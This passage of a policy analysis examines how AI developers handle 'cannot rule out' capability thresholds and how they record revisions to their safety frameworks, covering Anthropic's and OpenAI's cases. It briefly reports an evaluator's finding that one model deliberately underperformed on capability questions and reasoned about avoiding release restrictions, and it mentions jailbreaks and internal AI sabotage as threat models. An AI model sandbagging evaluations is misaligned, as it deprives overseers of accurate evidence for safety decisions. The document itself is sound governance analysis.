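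A developer that can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold may make a precautionary designation, which means treating the model as if it had. Anthropic (2024) made this a rule in the version of its policy that took effect in October 2024. To keep its ordinary safeguards, the company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. This required a convincing case that it had found the most important threat models, and strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Its researchers also had to try hard to get dangerous results from a version without safety training, and to forecast how the results might change before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not meet these requirements, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold.

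This rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. If developers had to add safeguards only after finding that a model had reached a threshold, a company that tested badly, or not at all, would never have to add any.

### What the phrase tells a reader

A "cannot rule out" finding doesn't give a probability. The chance that the model is above the threshold depends on how likely that was before the test and how often the test is wrong.

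In an invented example, 10 per cent of AI models are above a threshold. A test clears 60 per cent of the models below it and, by mistake, 5 per cent of those above it. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test clears the model | 5 | 540 | 545 |
| Test does not clear the model | 95 | 360 | 455 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

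A model that the test doesn't clear has about a 21 per cent chance (95 in 455) of being above the threshold, while a cleared model has about a 0.9 per cent chance (5 in 545). Nearly four in five of the models that get extra safeguards therefore don't need them.

The 21 per cent figure depends heavily on how often the test clears models that are below the threshold. If it cleared only 10 per cent of them, a model that it didn't clear would have a 10.5 per cent chance of being above the threshold, hardly more than before the test. If it cleared 95 per cent, the chance would be 68 per cent. The developer would write "we cannot rule out" in every case, so readers learn little from the phrase unless the record also includes the test's error rates and the starting probability.

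Developers don't know these error rates, because they have seldom established whether a model had crossed a threshold. They can still estimate them roughly and explain whether they designed the test to avoid missing dangerous models or to avoid false alarms.

Even a modest probability that a model is above the threshold can justify adding safeguards. Suppose that safeguards on a model that needs them prevent harm 20 times as great as the burden they impose. The developer should then add them whenever that probability exceeds one in 20, or 5 per cent, so it should add them at 21 per cent but not at 0.9 per cent.

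### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model. The relevant threshold was for chemical and biological weapons, and at the time it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but could not rule it out.

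The evidence came mostly from comparing Opus 4 with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did clearly better on tasks that stand in for weapons work, including virus acquisition, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic concluded that it did not come near the threshold.

A comparison like this shows that a model has improved, but not whether it has passed a fixed level. Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 and noted that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. It also listed uncertainties in its threat models that it would keep watching, such as how long an attacker would need access to the model and how many potential attackers there were.

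Anthropic made the designation partly to test and refine the ASL-3 protections before they became necessary, which it had expected to happen soon. It added filters that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. It also limited how fast data can leave its systems, which makes AI models harder to steal because they are so large. The company accepted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

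Anthropic had still not settled the question nine months later. *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* (Samadi, 2026) paraphrases a passage from the company's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic acknowledges significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 and more advanced models actually pose. The risk is hard to measure because attackers differ in skill, experts disagree about how much practical know-how matters, and testers have to use substitutes for the dangerous tasks. By then Anthropic was using Opus 4 as a reference point, giving ASL-3 safeguards to every model about as capable or more capable, even though Opus 4's own status was still unknown.

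According to Samadi, Anthropic reserves expensive uplift trials for less advanced models near the boundary. This is a sensible use of money, because a trial can change a model's safeguards only if the model is near the boundary. But it also makes it unlikely that anyone will find out whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI had a different reason for caution with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the system as High for biology and chemistry, while stating that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, and each improvement since then looked minor on its own. A developer that only checks whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last could pass a threshold in small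 steps without noticing.

The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that require a wide search of the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while the older model o3 averaged 1.5. ChatGPT agent also failed on hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong. During two other tests, its behaviour appeared to change. It began to answer after one short step of reasoning and scored below o3, so the results of those two tests may understate its ability.

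OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. On average, they rated its success on the tasks at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment. Some of its mistakes could have delayed a semi-experienced person by months.

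The clearest signs of uplift therefore concerned people with more experience than the novices in OpenAI's threshold. There was no trial of ChatGPT agent with novices, as the laboratory trial of 153 novices running that summer did not include it.

OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent without waiting for definitive evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that they included refusals and a system that flags potentially unsafe requests for expert review. The following month, OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. It was still "treating" new models as High in February 2026. By then the precaution had become routine, and OpenAI had apparently not settled whether ChatGPT agent had needed it.

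### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI gave more detailed reasoning for GPT-5.3-Codex. It defines a model as High for cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and using important security flaws. OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways in, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a benchmark and a pass mark for each skill.

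OpenAI considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High. It can therefore rule out High for a model that fails any of them, but a model that passes them all may or may not be High. OpenAI wants very few mistaken clearances and accepts many false alarms.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. An attack counted as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 trials. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success per trial would manage that about 81 per cent of the time. This scoring is suitable for spotting a possible danger but doesn't show that the model can attack reliably.

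The evidence on consistency was weaker. OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex because it wasn't consistent enough. OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, in which models look for flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex 90 per cent. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. If those three successes put GPT-5.3-Codex over the pass mark, the finding could easily have been different.

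OpenAI lacked a test against an active defence. Its practice networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders who might notice and stop GPT-5.3-Codex. An outside security company, Irregular, found that the model was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection (53 per cent against 52). The model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Publishing these results was good practice because they count against the designation.

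OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored accounts, and required frequent users of risky functions to verify their identity. It later extended the protections to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose OpenAI model to have them.

Summaries omitted some of the doubt. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", which sounds like a finding that it had reached the threshold. In August OpenAI described its previous models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at" High. In September it described the February model as one it had "treated as" High. "Treated as" is the accurate wording, and it suggests that OpenAI had never settled whether the model reached the threshold.

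### Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI did settle the question for Astra. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help beyond a general goal, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of strong test results. It called the evaluations preliminary, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.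 On 18 August, OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may meet" the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

The designation came on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence the company had gathered. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and while taking it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

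Working attacks like these are much better evidence than a benchmark score. But the threshold requires attacks on "many" systems, and the expert-led examples cover one browser and one operating system, so readers have to trust OpenAI about the rest.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and initially limited its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also mistakenly stop other users' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT might be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a business ran through its own software would stop. The delay is harder to attribute to the Astra finding, because OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after a separate security incident.

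### Ruling out a threshold when the tests run out

A benchmark is saturated when AI models score close to the maximum. The developer can then no longer use a low score to rule out a capability, so it has to build a harder test or rely on people's judgment.

In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on its staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. SmarterX reported that the decision "came down to" a survey of 16 employees, which METR later criticised. Such a survey is useful because employees see the model fail at their own work every day, including in ways that no benchmark covers. But they may overestimate how hard they are to replace, and they work for a company that wants to release its products.

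A survey has error rates, just as a test does. Suppose a staff survey clears 90 per cent of the models below a threshold but also 40 per cent of those above it. If 10 per cent of models are above the threshold, a cleared model has a 4.7 per cent chance of being one of them, about five times the chance in the earlier example. A company could learn something about these rates by asking employees to predict how a model will do on a set of real research tasks, and then testing the model on them.

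The record should also state which models the rule-out covers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's claims cover only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so don't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. If this limit isn't recorded, people may assume the rule-out also applies to the next model.

Anthropic also prepared for the possibility that it would soon be unable to rule out that a model had reached a threshold. In a statement that NDTV quoted, the company said it knew when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that future models would be close to its next threshold for automated AI research. It therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model, which let it take this extra precaution without first deciding whether a model had reached the threshold.

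By August 2026 Anthropic had scores for how well its models could substitute for its researchers. According to thezvi, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, and an unreleased model scored 62.8 per cent. Readers can follow a score more easily than a survey, but a score supports a rule-out only if the company decided in advance which score would be too high.

A low score is also misleading if the model wasn't trying. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI ruled out High for AI self-improvement mainly because of the model's results on two engineering tests. The card also includes a finding by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities, and in some cases had reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo's examples were biology and chemistry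 questions, not the engineering tests, but a rule-out still depends on the assumption that the model did its best, so that assumption belongs in the log. OpenAI deals with a related problem by counting refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that declining to answer doesn't make a model look incapable.

Expert judgment is more convincing when the experts have tried specific tasks. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked specialists to test whether the model could help design a new biological threat and to rate each session against written risk levels. They rated no session as Critical and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. Readers can challenge the tasks or the risk levels, but they couldn't if the record contained only the experts' overall impression.

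Outsiders can't check a company's claim that a model doesn't need a higher safety level if the company hasn't published that level's definition. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it also ruled out a need for the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define it before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had changed how the levels worked. That answers the charge that Anthropic broke a current rule, but readers still can't tell from it how far below ASL-4 the model was.

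### What the entry should contain

The developer in the extortion case has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its AI model got from a stolen login to the valuable files in two of ten attempts, and the developer's decision would change at a success rate of one in nine. Ten attempts are too few to rule out that rate, because a model with a true rate of one in nine would fail all ten about 31 per cent of the time. The entry below, which is also invented, includes what the developer would need to reach a finding.

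| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Where a stolen login is not enough, the AI model gets to the files more than one time in nine |
| Finding | Not ruled out. Treated as reached |
| Evidence | Two successes in ten attempts |
| Estimated chance of being above | About 75 per cent, the testers' own estimate |
| Missing evidence | More attempts, and a practice network with a security team |
| What would settle it | 100 attempts on such a network. Five successes or fewer: ruled out. 17 or more: reached. Anything between: still open |
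| Review date | Three months after release, or earlier if the developer changes the model |
| If the date passes without a result | The safeguards stay, and the head of cyber testing explains the delay in writing |
| Cost of precaution | Filters block about one in 50 requests from legitimate security testers |
| Owner | Head of cyber testing |

The developer should choose the limits of five and 17 before it runs the test. If the true rate were exactly one in nine, each of these results would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. If the rate is one in five, as the small test suggests, the larger test would have about a four in five chance of showing that the model had reached the threshold.

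The review date matters because a developer has little reason to revisit a precautionary designation once the safeguards are in place. Proving that the model was below the threshold costs money, and by the time the developer has done so, a newer model may need the safeguards anyway. This may be why Anthropic never determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

The harm caused by precautions is the easiest field to leave out, because most of it falls on people other than the developer. For example, a security tester who can't get help with a legitimate job may use another company's model. If the developer records how often this happens, it can weigh the harm against the chance that the safeguards are needed, and may find that it can narrow a filter instead of removing it.

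### Does the phrase avoid a finding?

A company that writes "we cannot rule out" can't be proved wrong, because it can say it gave a warning if the model causes harm and that it was being careful if the model doesn't. A developer can also use the phrase as a reason to stop testing when the answer might be inconvenient.

Outsiders may also be unable to check the safeguards that follow a designation. If they can check neither the designation nor the safeguards, they have little reason for confidence. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical post about OpenAI's release, objects that the company did not say whether it had put its High-level security controls in place. It adds that the standard is so vague that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

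Defenders reply that waiting for proof would be worse. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune accepted that the company could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence. The trial with 153 novices supports the defenders' argument, because it took two months and was still too small to settle whether AI helped. A developer that waited for a larger trial could release several more models before it had an answer.

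The defenders are right that a developer should act before it has a finding, but it should not leave the question open indefinitely. OpenAI needed only 25 days to answer it for Astra. The question is harder to answer for biology, because testers can show that a cyberattack works by running it on their own computers, but nobody can ethically ask a novice to build a biological weapon. For a biological threshold, the developer may have to record that no available test will settle the question, and list the partial evidence that would raise or lower the probability that the model has reached the threshold.

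Publishing that probability would remove much of the evasion. A developer that wrote "about 20 per cent" instead of "cannot rule out" would give readers a claim to compare with its safeguards and with later evidence. Over many designations at 20 per cent, about one in five of the models should turn out to be above the threshold.

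## Change logs and stated reasons for revision

A developer can also change whether a model meets a threshold by rewriting the threshold. Sometimes it should, because the first wording was a guess. But someone who reads only the latest version can't tell whether the developer corrected the threshold or weakened it. They need a changelog, a dated list of what changed between versions and why.

### What an entry should contain

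Suppose new police data suggest that the extortion group makes about 180 attempts a year instead of the 200 in assumption A1. The expected number of successes falls from 16.2 to 14.6, just below the threshold of 15. An entry for this invented change could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Approved 3 March, in force from 10 March |
| Old text | The group makes 200 attempts a year, with or without the AI model |
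| New text | The group makes 180 attempts a year, with or without the AI model |
| Type of change | New evidence |
| Evidence | Police data on 14 similar groups, replacing older reports on five |
| Proposed and approved by | Head of threat intelligence, head of safety |
| Objections | The head of cyber testing wanted to finish the larger test of A2 first |
| Effect on the result | 16.2 becomes 14.6, below the threshold of 15 |
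| Effect on earlier decisions | The old figure led the developer to add stronger safeguards. They stay until the larger test of A2 is finished |

If the developer wrote only "updated the number of attempts", the entry would be accurate, but readers wouldn't know that the result had crossed the threshold. They need the old and new text to see the size of the change, and the effect on the result to see whether it matters.

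People can use the last field to see which decisions to reopen. The developer may have added safeguards it didn't need if an old estimate was too high, or may already have released something it shouldn't have if the estimate was too low.

### Evidence, clarification and difficulty

The developer could get below its threshold in two other ways. It could clarify that the threshold counts only the extortions that the AI model adds, which gives 16.2 − 6 = 10.2. Or it could find that the safeguards won't be ready by the launch date and raise the threshold to 20. In both cases it could drop the stronger safeguards, as it could with the police data, but without learning anything new about the group.

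A clarification is legitimate if it states what the authors meant all along, which readers can check by looking at how the developer applied the threshold before. Raising the threshold can also be legitimate if the required safeguard turns out to be impossible to build, or to cost far more than the harm it prevents. In that case, the entry should state that the developer couldn't meet its own rule.

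Companies have a motive to present this last kind of change as a clarification or a response to evidence, and a change often has several reasons. It helps to ask whether the company would have made the change if the old rule had been easy to meet.

### Anthropic's log, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic keeps the most detailed public change log of any developer discussed here. It has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, four of them between April and July 2026. The table summarises the main changes Anthropic lists in the log at the end of the policy and on its web page.

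| Version | Added or redefined | Dropped or narrowed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research | Autonomous replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards. Full tests at least every six months instead of three | The old threshold was provisional, and frequent deadlines crowded out better tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes. The AI research threshold becomes two | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
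| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing | Protection against theft by insiders with access to the model | Such theft adds little to the threats concerned |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports and public safety goals | The promise to pause whatever rivals do | Not in the log, which links to a separate post |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer AI research threshold. A statement that Anthropic may pause anyway | Nothing | Readers had found the wording unclear |
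| 3.2, April 2026 | More powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A new wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the entry | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A new wording of the AI research threshold. A duty to disclose redactions | Unredacted risk reports for all regular-clearance staff | Ambiguous wording, and sensitive information in a growing company |

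Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly an AI system's ability to keep copies of itself running without human help. A model that reached it automatically needed stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now believed these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards.

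This reason is candid, but Anthropic gives no evidence for it. Readers can't tell whether the company ran tests, consulted experts or just thought about the question for another year. A developer that adopts a threshold as a placeholder should label it as one from the start, so a later change doesn't look like a retreat.

The change from three months to six illustrates how reasons can mix. In the log, Anthropic explains that the shorter interval made teams run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. On its web page, Anthropic adds that it had just finished a round of tests three days late. It lists this among four cases from the policy's first year in which it fell short of the full letter of its own rules:

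- It replaced its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which the old text could be read as requiring.
- It left some basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model out of some tests.
- It did not design its tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned, because nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence.

Anthropic changed or clarified the rules in response to three of the four cases, including the late tests. After the case of the missing techniques, it began to track such gaps systematically. It judged that all four cases had posed minimal risk. The stated reason, thoroughness, may well be sincere, since excusing a three-day delay wouldn't have required doubling the interval. But someone who read only the log wouldn't know that Anthropic had missed the deadline. The web page presents the shortfall and the new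 rule side by side, so readers can judge for themselves.

The labels in the log also need checking. Anthropic lists one change under a heading that begins "Clarified", but the change narrowed its ordinary security standard by removing a commitment to protect against distillation, in which someone trains another model on an AI model's answers. Anthropic gave a reasonable argument for the removal, which was that the models covered by this standard weren't yet dangerous enough for distillation to matter.

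### The promise that disappeared from the web page

In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It recorded this change in the log, arguing that the promise added needless complexity. On the web page, it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but didn't mention the promise this commitment replaced.

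This mattered two months later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and critics complained that the company had not defined the next level. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* had to be updated after publication to explain that the web page doesn't highlight the change, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked there discusses it. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a place where even a journalist writing about it could miss it.

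Marked-up copies would solve much of this problem, because readers could see deletions without relying on a summary. Anthropic's page lists them for version 2.2 and for the four updates after version 3.0, but not for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which contain most of the major changes. For a complete rewrite such as 3.0, a table matching each old commitment to its replacement would be easier to read than a marked-up copy.

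### Insiders, eight days before Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed one footnote. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4 under ASL-3, which includes a standard for preventing theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the company's filters. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. Version 2.2 also excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

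Anthropic justified the change with its threat models. For weapons, it worried that large numbers of people would get an AI model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the filters on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought employees hardly affected the risk, because few of them could steal the weights. For automated AI research, it saw the main danger as sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

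The log attached to version 2.2 contains the argument in the same words as in the 2026 versions. Greenblatt was disputing it on 23 May in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), so it was public by then. Anthropic therefore didn't add it long afterwards to answer critics.

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" so it could meet the requirement. The new exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. It could also weaken protection against outsiders, since criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Someone might steal the model for commercial reasons, and copies could then spread to people who wanted weapons. A rival with weaker safeguards could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

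The point about copies is the strongest because it challenges an assumption in Anthropic's argument. The number of employees who could steal the model matters less if a single thief can post it online. Anthropic could reply that thieves would rather keep or sell a valuable model than give it away. The entry doesn't discuss this.

Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic hadn't met the old standard when it changed the footnote, but accepted that temporary measures might have kept it within the rules. Greenblatt didn't think a period of weaker security for Opus 4 was very serious in itself, and praised the company for publishing and explaining its changes.

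The entry has a date, a description of the old and new rules, and a real argument, which is more than most developers provide. It omits the number of employees involved, the coming launch, and whether Anthropic's security had met the old standard on 14 May. One sentence on that last point would have confirmed or dispelled the most damaging suspicion.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 is the largest change in the policy's history, but its entry is one of the shortest in the change log. In two sentences, Anthropic calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate post for a summary and the reasons behind it.

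The main reason is also in the introduction to the policy. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the world may be less safe. It has replaced the old promise with conditional ones. For example, it promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

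Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The change therefore rests on a forecast, which belongs in an assumption log alongside a warning sign, meaning an event that would suggest the forecast is wrong. One possible example came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it improved its safeguards. This is some evidence that a competitor will slow down for safety reasons, although a two-week pause is a weak test. If several companies agreed to longer pauses, Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise would become much weaker, and readers could fairly ask Anthropic to restore it.

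Smaller changes are easy to miss in a rewrite. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish each new policy "before any changes take effect". In version 3.0 this became "prior to or on its effective date", so outsiders may no longer get advance notice.

### One threshold, several definitions

The AI research threshold shows how much small revisions can change a definition. Version 2.0 introduced it for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development. In version 2.1, Anthropic split it into two thresholds: the ability to replace an entry-level researcher and the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration".

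It defined the second ability by the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how well developers use it. Effective compute had grown by an estimated factor of 35 a year from 2018 to 2024. Two years of growth at that rate would be a factor of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000. A model would cross the threshold if effective compute grew that much in one year, or if Anthropic projected that it would.

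On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out the entry-level threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and added one for AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage, which seems to cover much of the same danger. Neither change appears in the log entry. The second of the earlier thresholds remained, expressed as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

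Readers then pointed out that this could mean doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers. These differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning. On its web page it called this a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy, but in the log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

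Version 3.4 also clarified whether AI tools that only offset a slowdown would cross the threshold. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its old rate, but AI tools restore it to the old rate. The tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because there could be a strong case that progress would continue at the same rate and not accelerate. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

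Each step has a plausible explanation, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the difficulty. But the last revision excludes a reading under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner. Crossing it can make outside review of a risk report mandatory, so the entry should have stated whether any existing model would have crossed it under the rejected reading. The entry for version 3.3 is weaker still, because readers can't tell from the phrase "better track the threat model of concern" whether the threshold for new biological weapons became easier or harder to reach.

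### Other developers' revisions

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the broadest study of developers' frameworks, scored those of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The criteria follow a proposal whose lead author also worked on the study, so other experts might weight them differently.

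xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, which let Stelling and colleagues compare versions. They found that both companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. The table sets some of their examples beside changes that OpenAI made in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025.

| Developer | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
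| OpenAI | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Other company policies cover persuasion | New criteria for tracked risks |
| OpenAI | Risk levels include "low" and "medium" | Only "High" and "Critical" remain | The lower levels played no part in practice |
| OpenAI | Safety drills | Drills have lower priority | Continuous testing of safeguards is more durable |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case "will be updated" through new tests and threat models | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" | No clear reason |
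| Google DeepMind | AI research threshold: substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" | No clear reason |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does | No clear reason |
| xAI | Outside experts test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted publications | No clear reason |
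| xAI | xAI notifies law enforcement "immediately" | It "may notify" them | No clear reason |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. When a company replaces "will" with "may" in a rule about safety cases, it can follow the rule by doing nothing. The new wording of Google DeepMind's AI research threshold is a subtler change. Suppose AI progress ran at 100 units a year from 2020 to 2024 and at 200 in 2025 and 2026. That is a doubling by the old standard. But if "historical rates" included all seven years, the average would be about 129, and progress would have to reach about 257 units a year to count as a doubling. Under that reading, faster progress raises the rate needed to reach the threshold.

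Google DeepMind also added a provision that lets it compare the extra risk from its model with the risk from competitors' models when it decides on a release. OpenAI added a similar clause in version 2, but it may lower its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Because OpenAI must announce the adjustment, there would be a public record of it even if the framework itself weren't revised.

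Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, or may have learned that an old commitment was badly designed. They object mainly that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without a changelog. Their finding comes from only two revisions, so it doesn't establish that weakening is typical of the industry. They offer no such comparison for the other frameworks, including Meta's.

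Their own paper gives two figures for how well a company would do if it copied all its peers' best practices, which they calculate by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. The summary says 54 per cent and the conclusion says 51 per cent. They may have updated one and not the other, but without a changelog readers can't tell which is current.

### OpenAI's twelve changes

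OpenAI lists 12 changes in the log for version 2 and says they reflect what it has learned. It gives a clear reason for some of them. For instance, it calls its earlier way of checking safeguards "flawed" because it had only repeated its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on. A model that refuses to answer will do badly on such tests, even if attackers can easily get round the refusals. OpenAI now examines each safeguard separately.

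Readers have to infer the reasons for other changes. OpenAI now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It moves persuasion out of the framework without stating which of these criteria it fails. Fortune reported that AI safety and security experts were split over the revision, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

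The explanation for removing "medium" is also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that "low" and "medium" had not been "operationally involved" in its work, but it had previously promised not to release a model above medium risk. The entry would be much more informative if it gave both that promise and the new rule, under which OpenAI can release a model with High capability once its safeguards are good enough.

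OpenAI introduces the list with "Key changes include", so readers can't assume that it is complete. Stelling and colleagues point out that in an earlier version of the framework, OpenAI included a dedicated team effort to find new kinds of risk and warned that the listed categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". None of the 12 items on the list mentions the loss of this effort. The loss matters because none of the 12 companies scored above 10 per cent on looking for unknown risks.

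OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. A change log entry that included both the group's recommendation and the final text would show whether leadership had followed the recommendation.

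The next revision should have a longer entry. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra. Eleven days later, it still described the update as future work (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), and two weeks after that it designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI had only stated an expectation, so missing it wouldn't break a rule. But the log should record whether the update came before or after the designation, and which rules governed Astra in the meantime.

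OpenAI has so far given two reasons for revising the framework, the evidence about Astra and a security incident during testing. It wants the framework to cover training as well as release, and to combine monitoring, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and security. These changes would probably make the framework stricter. Additions deserve the same scrutiny as removals, though, because a company can announce several new safeguards and drop an old one in the same revision.

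### Should developers be free to revise?

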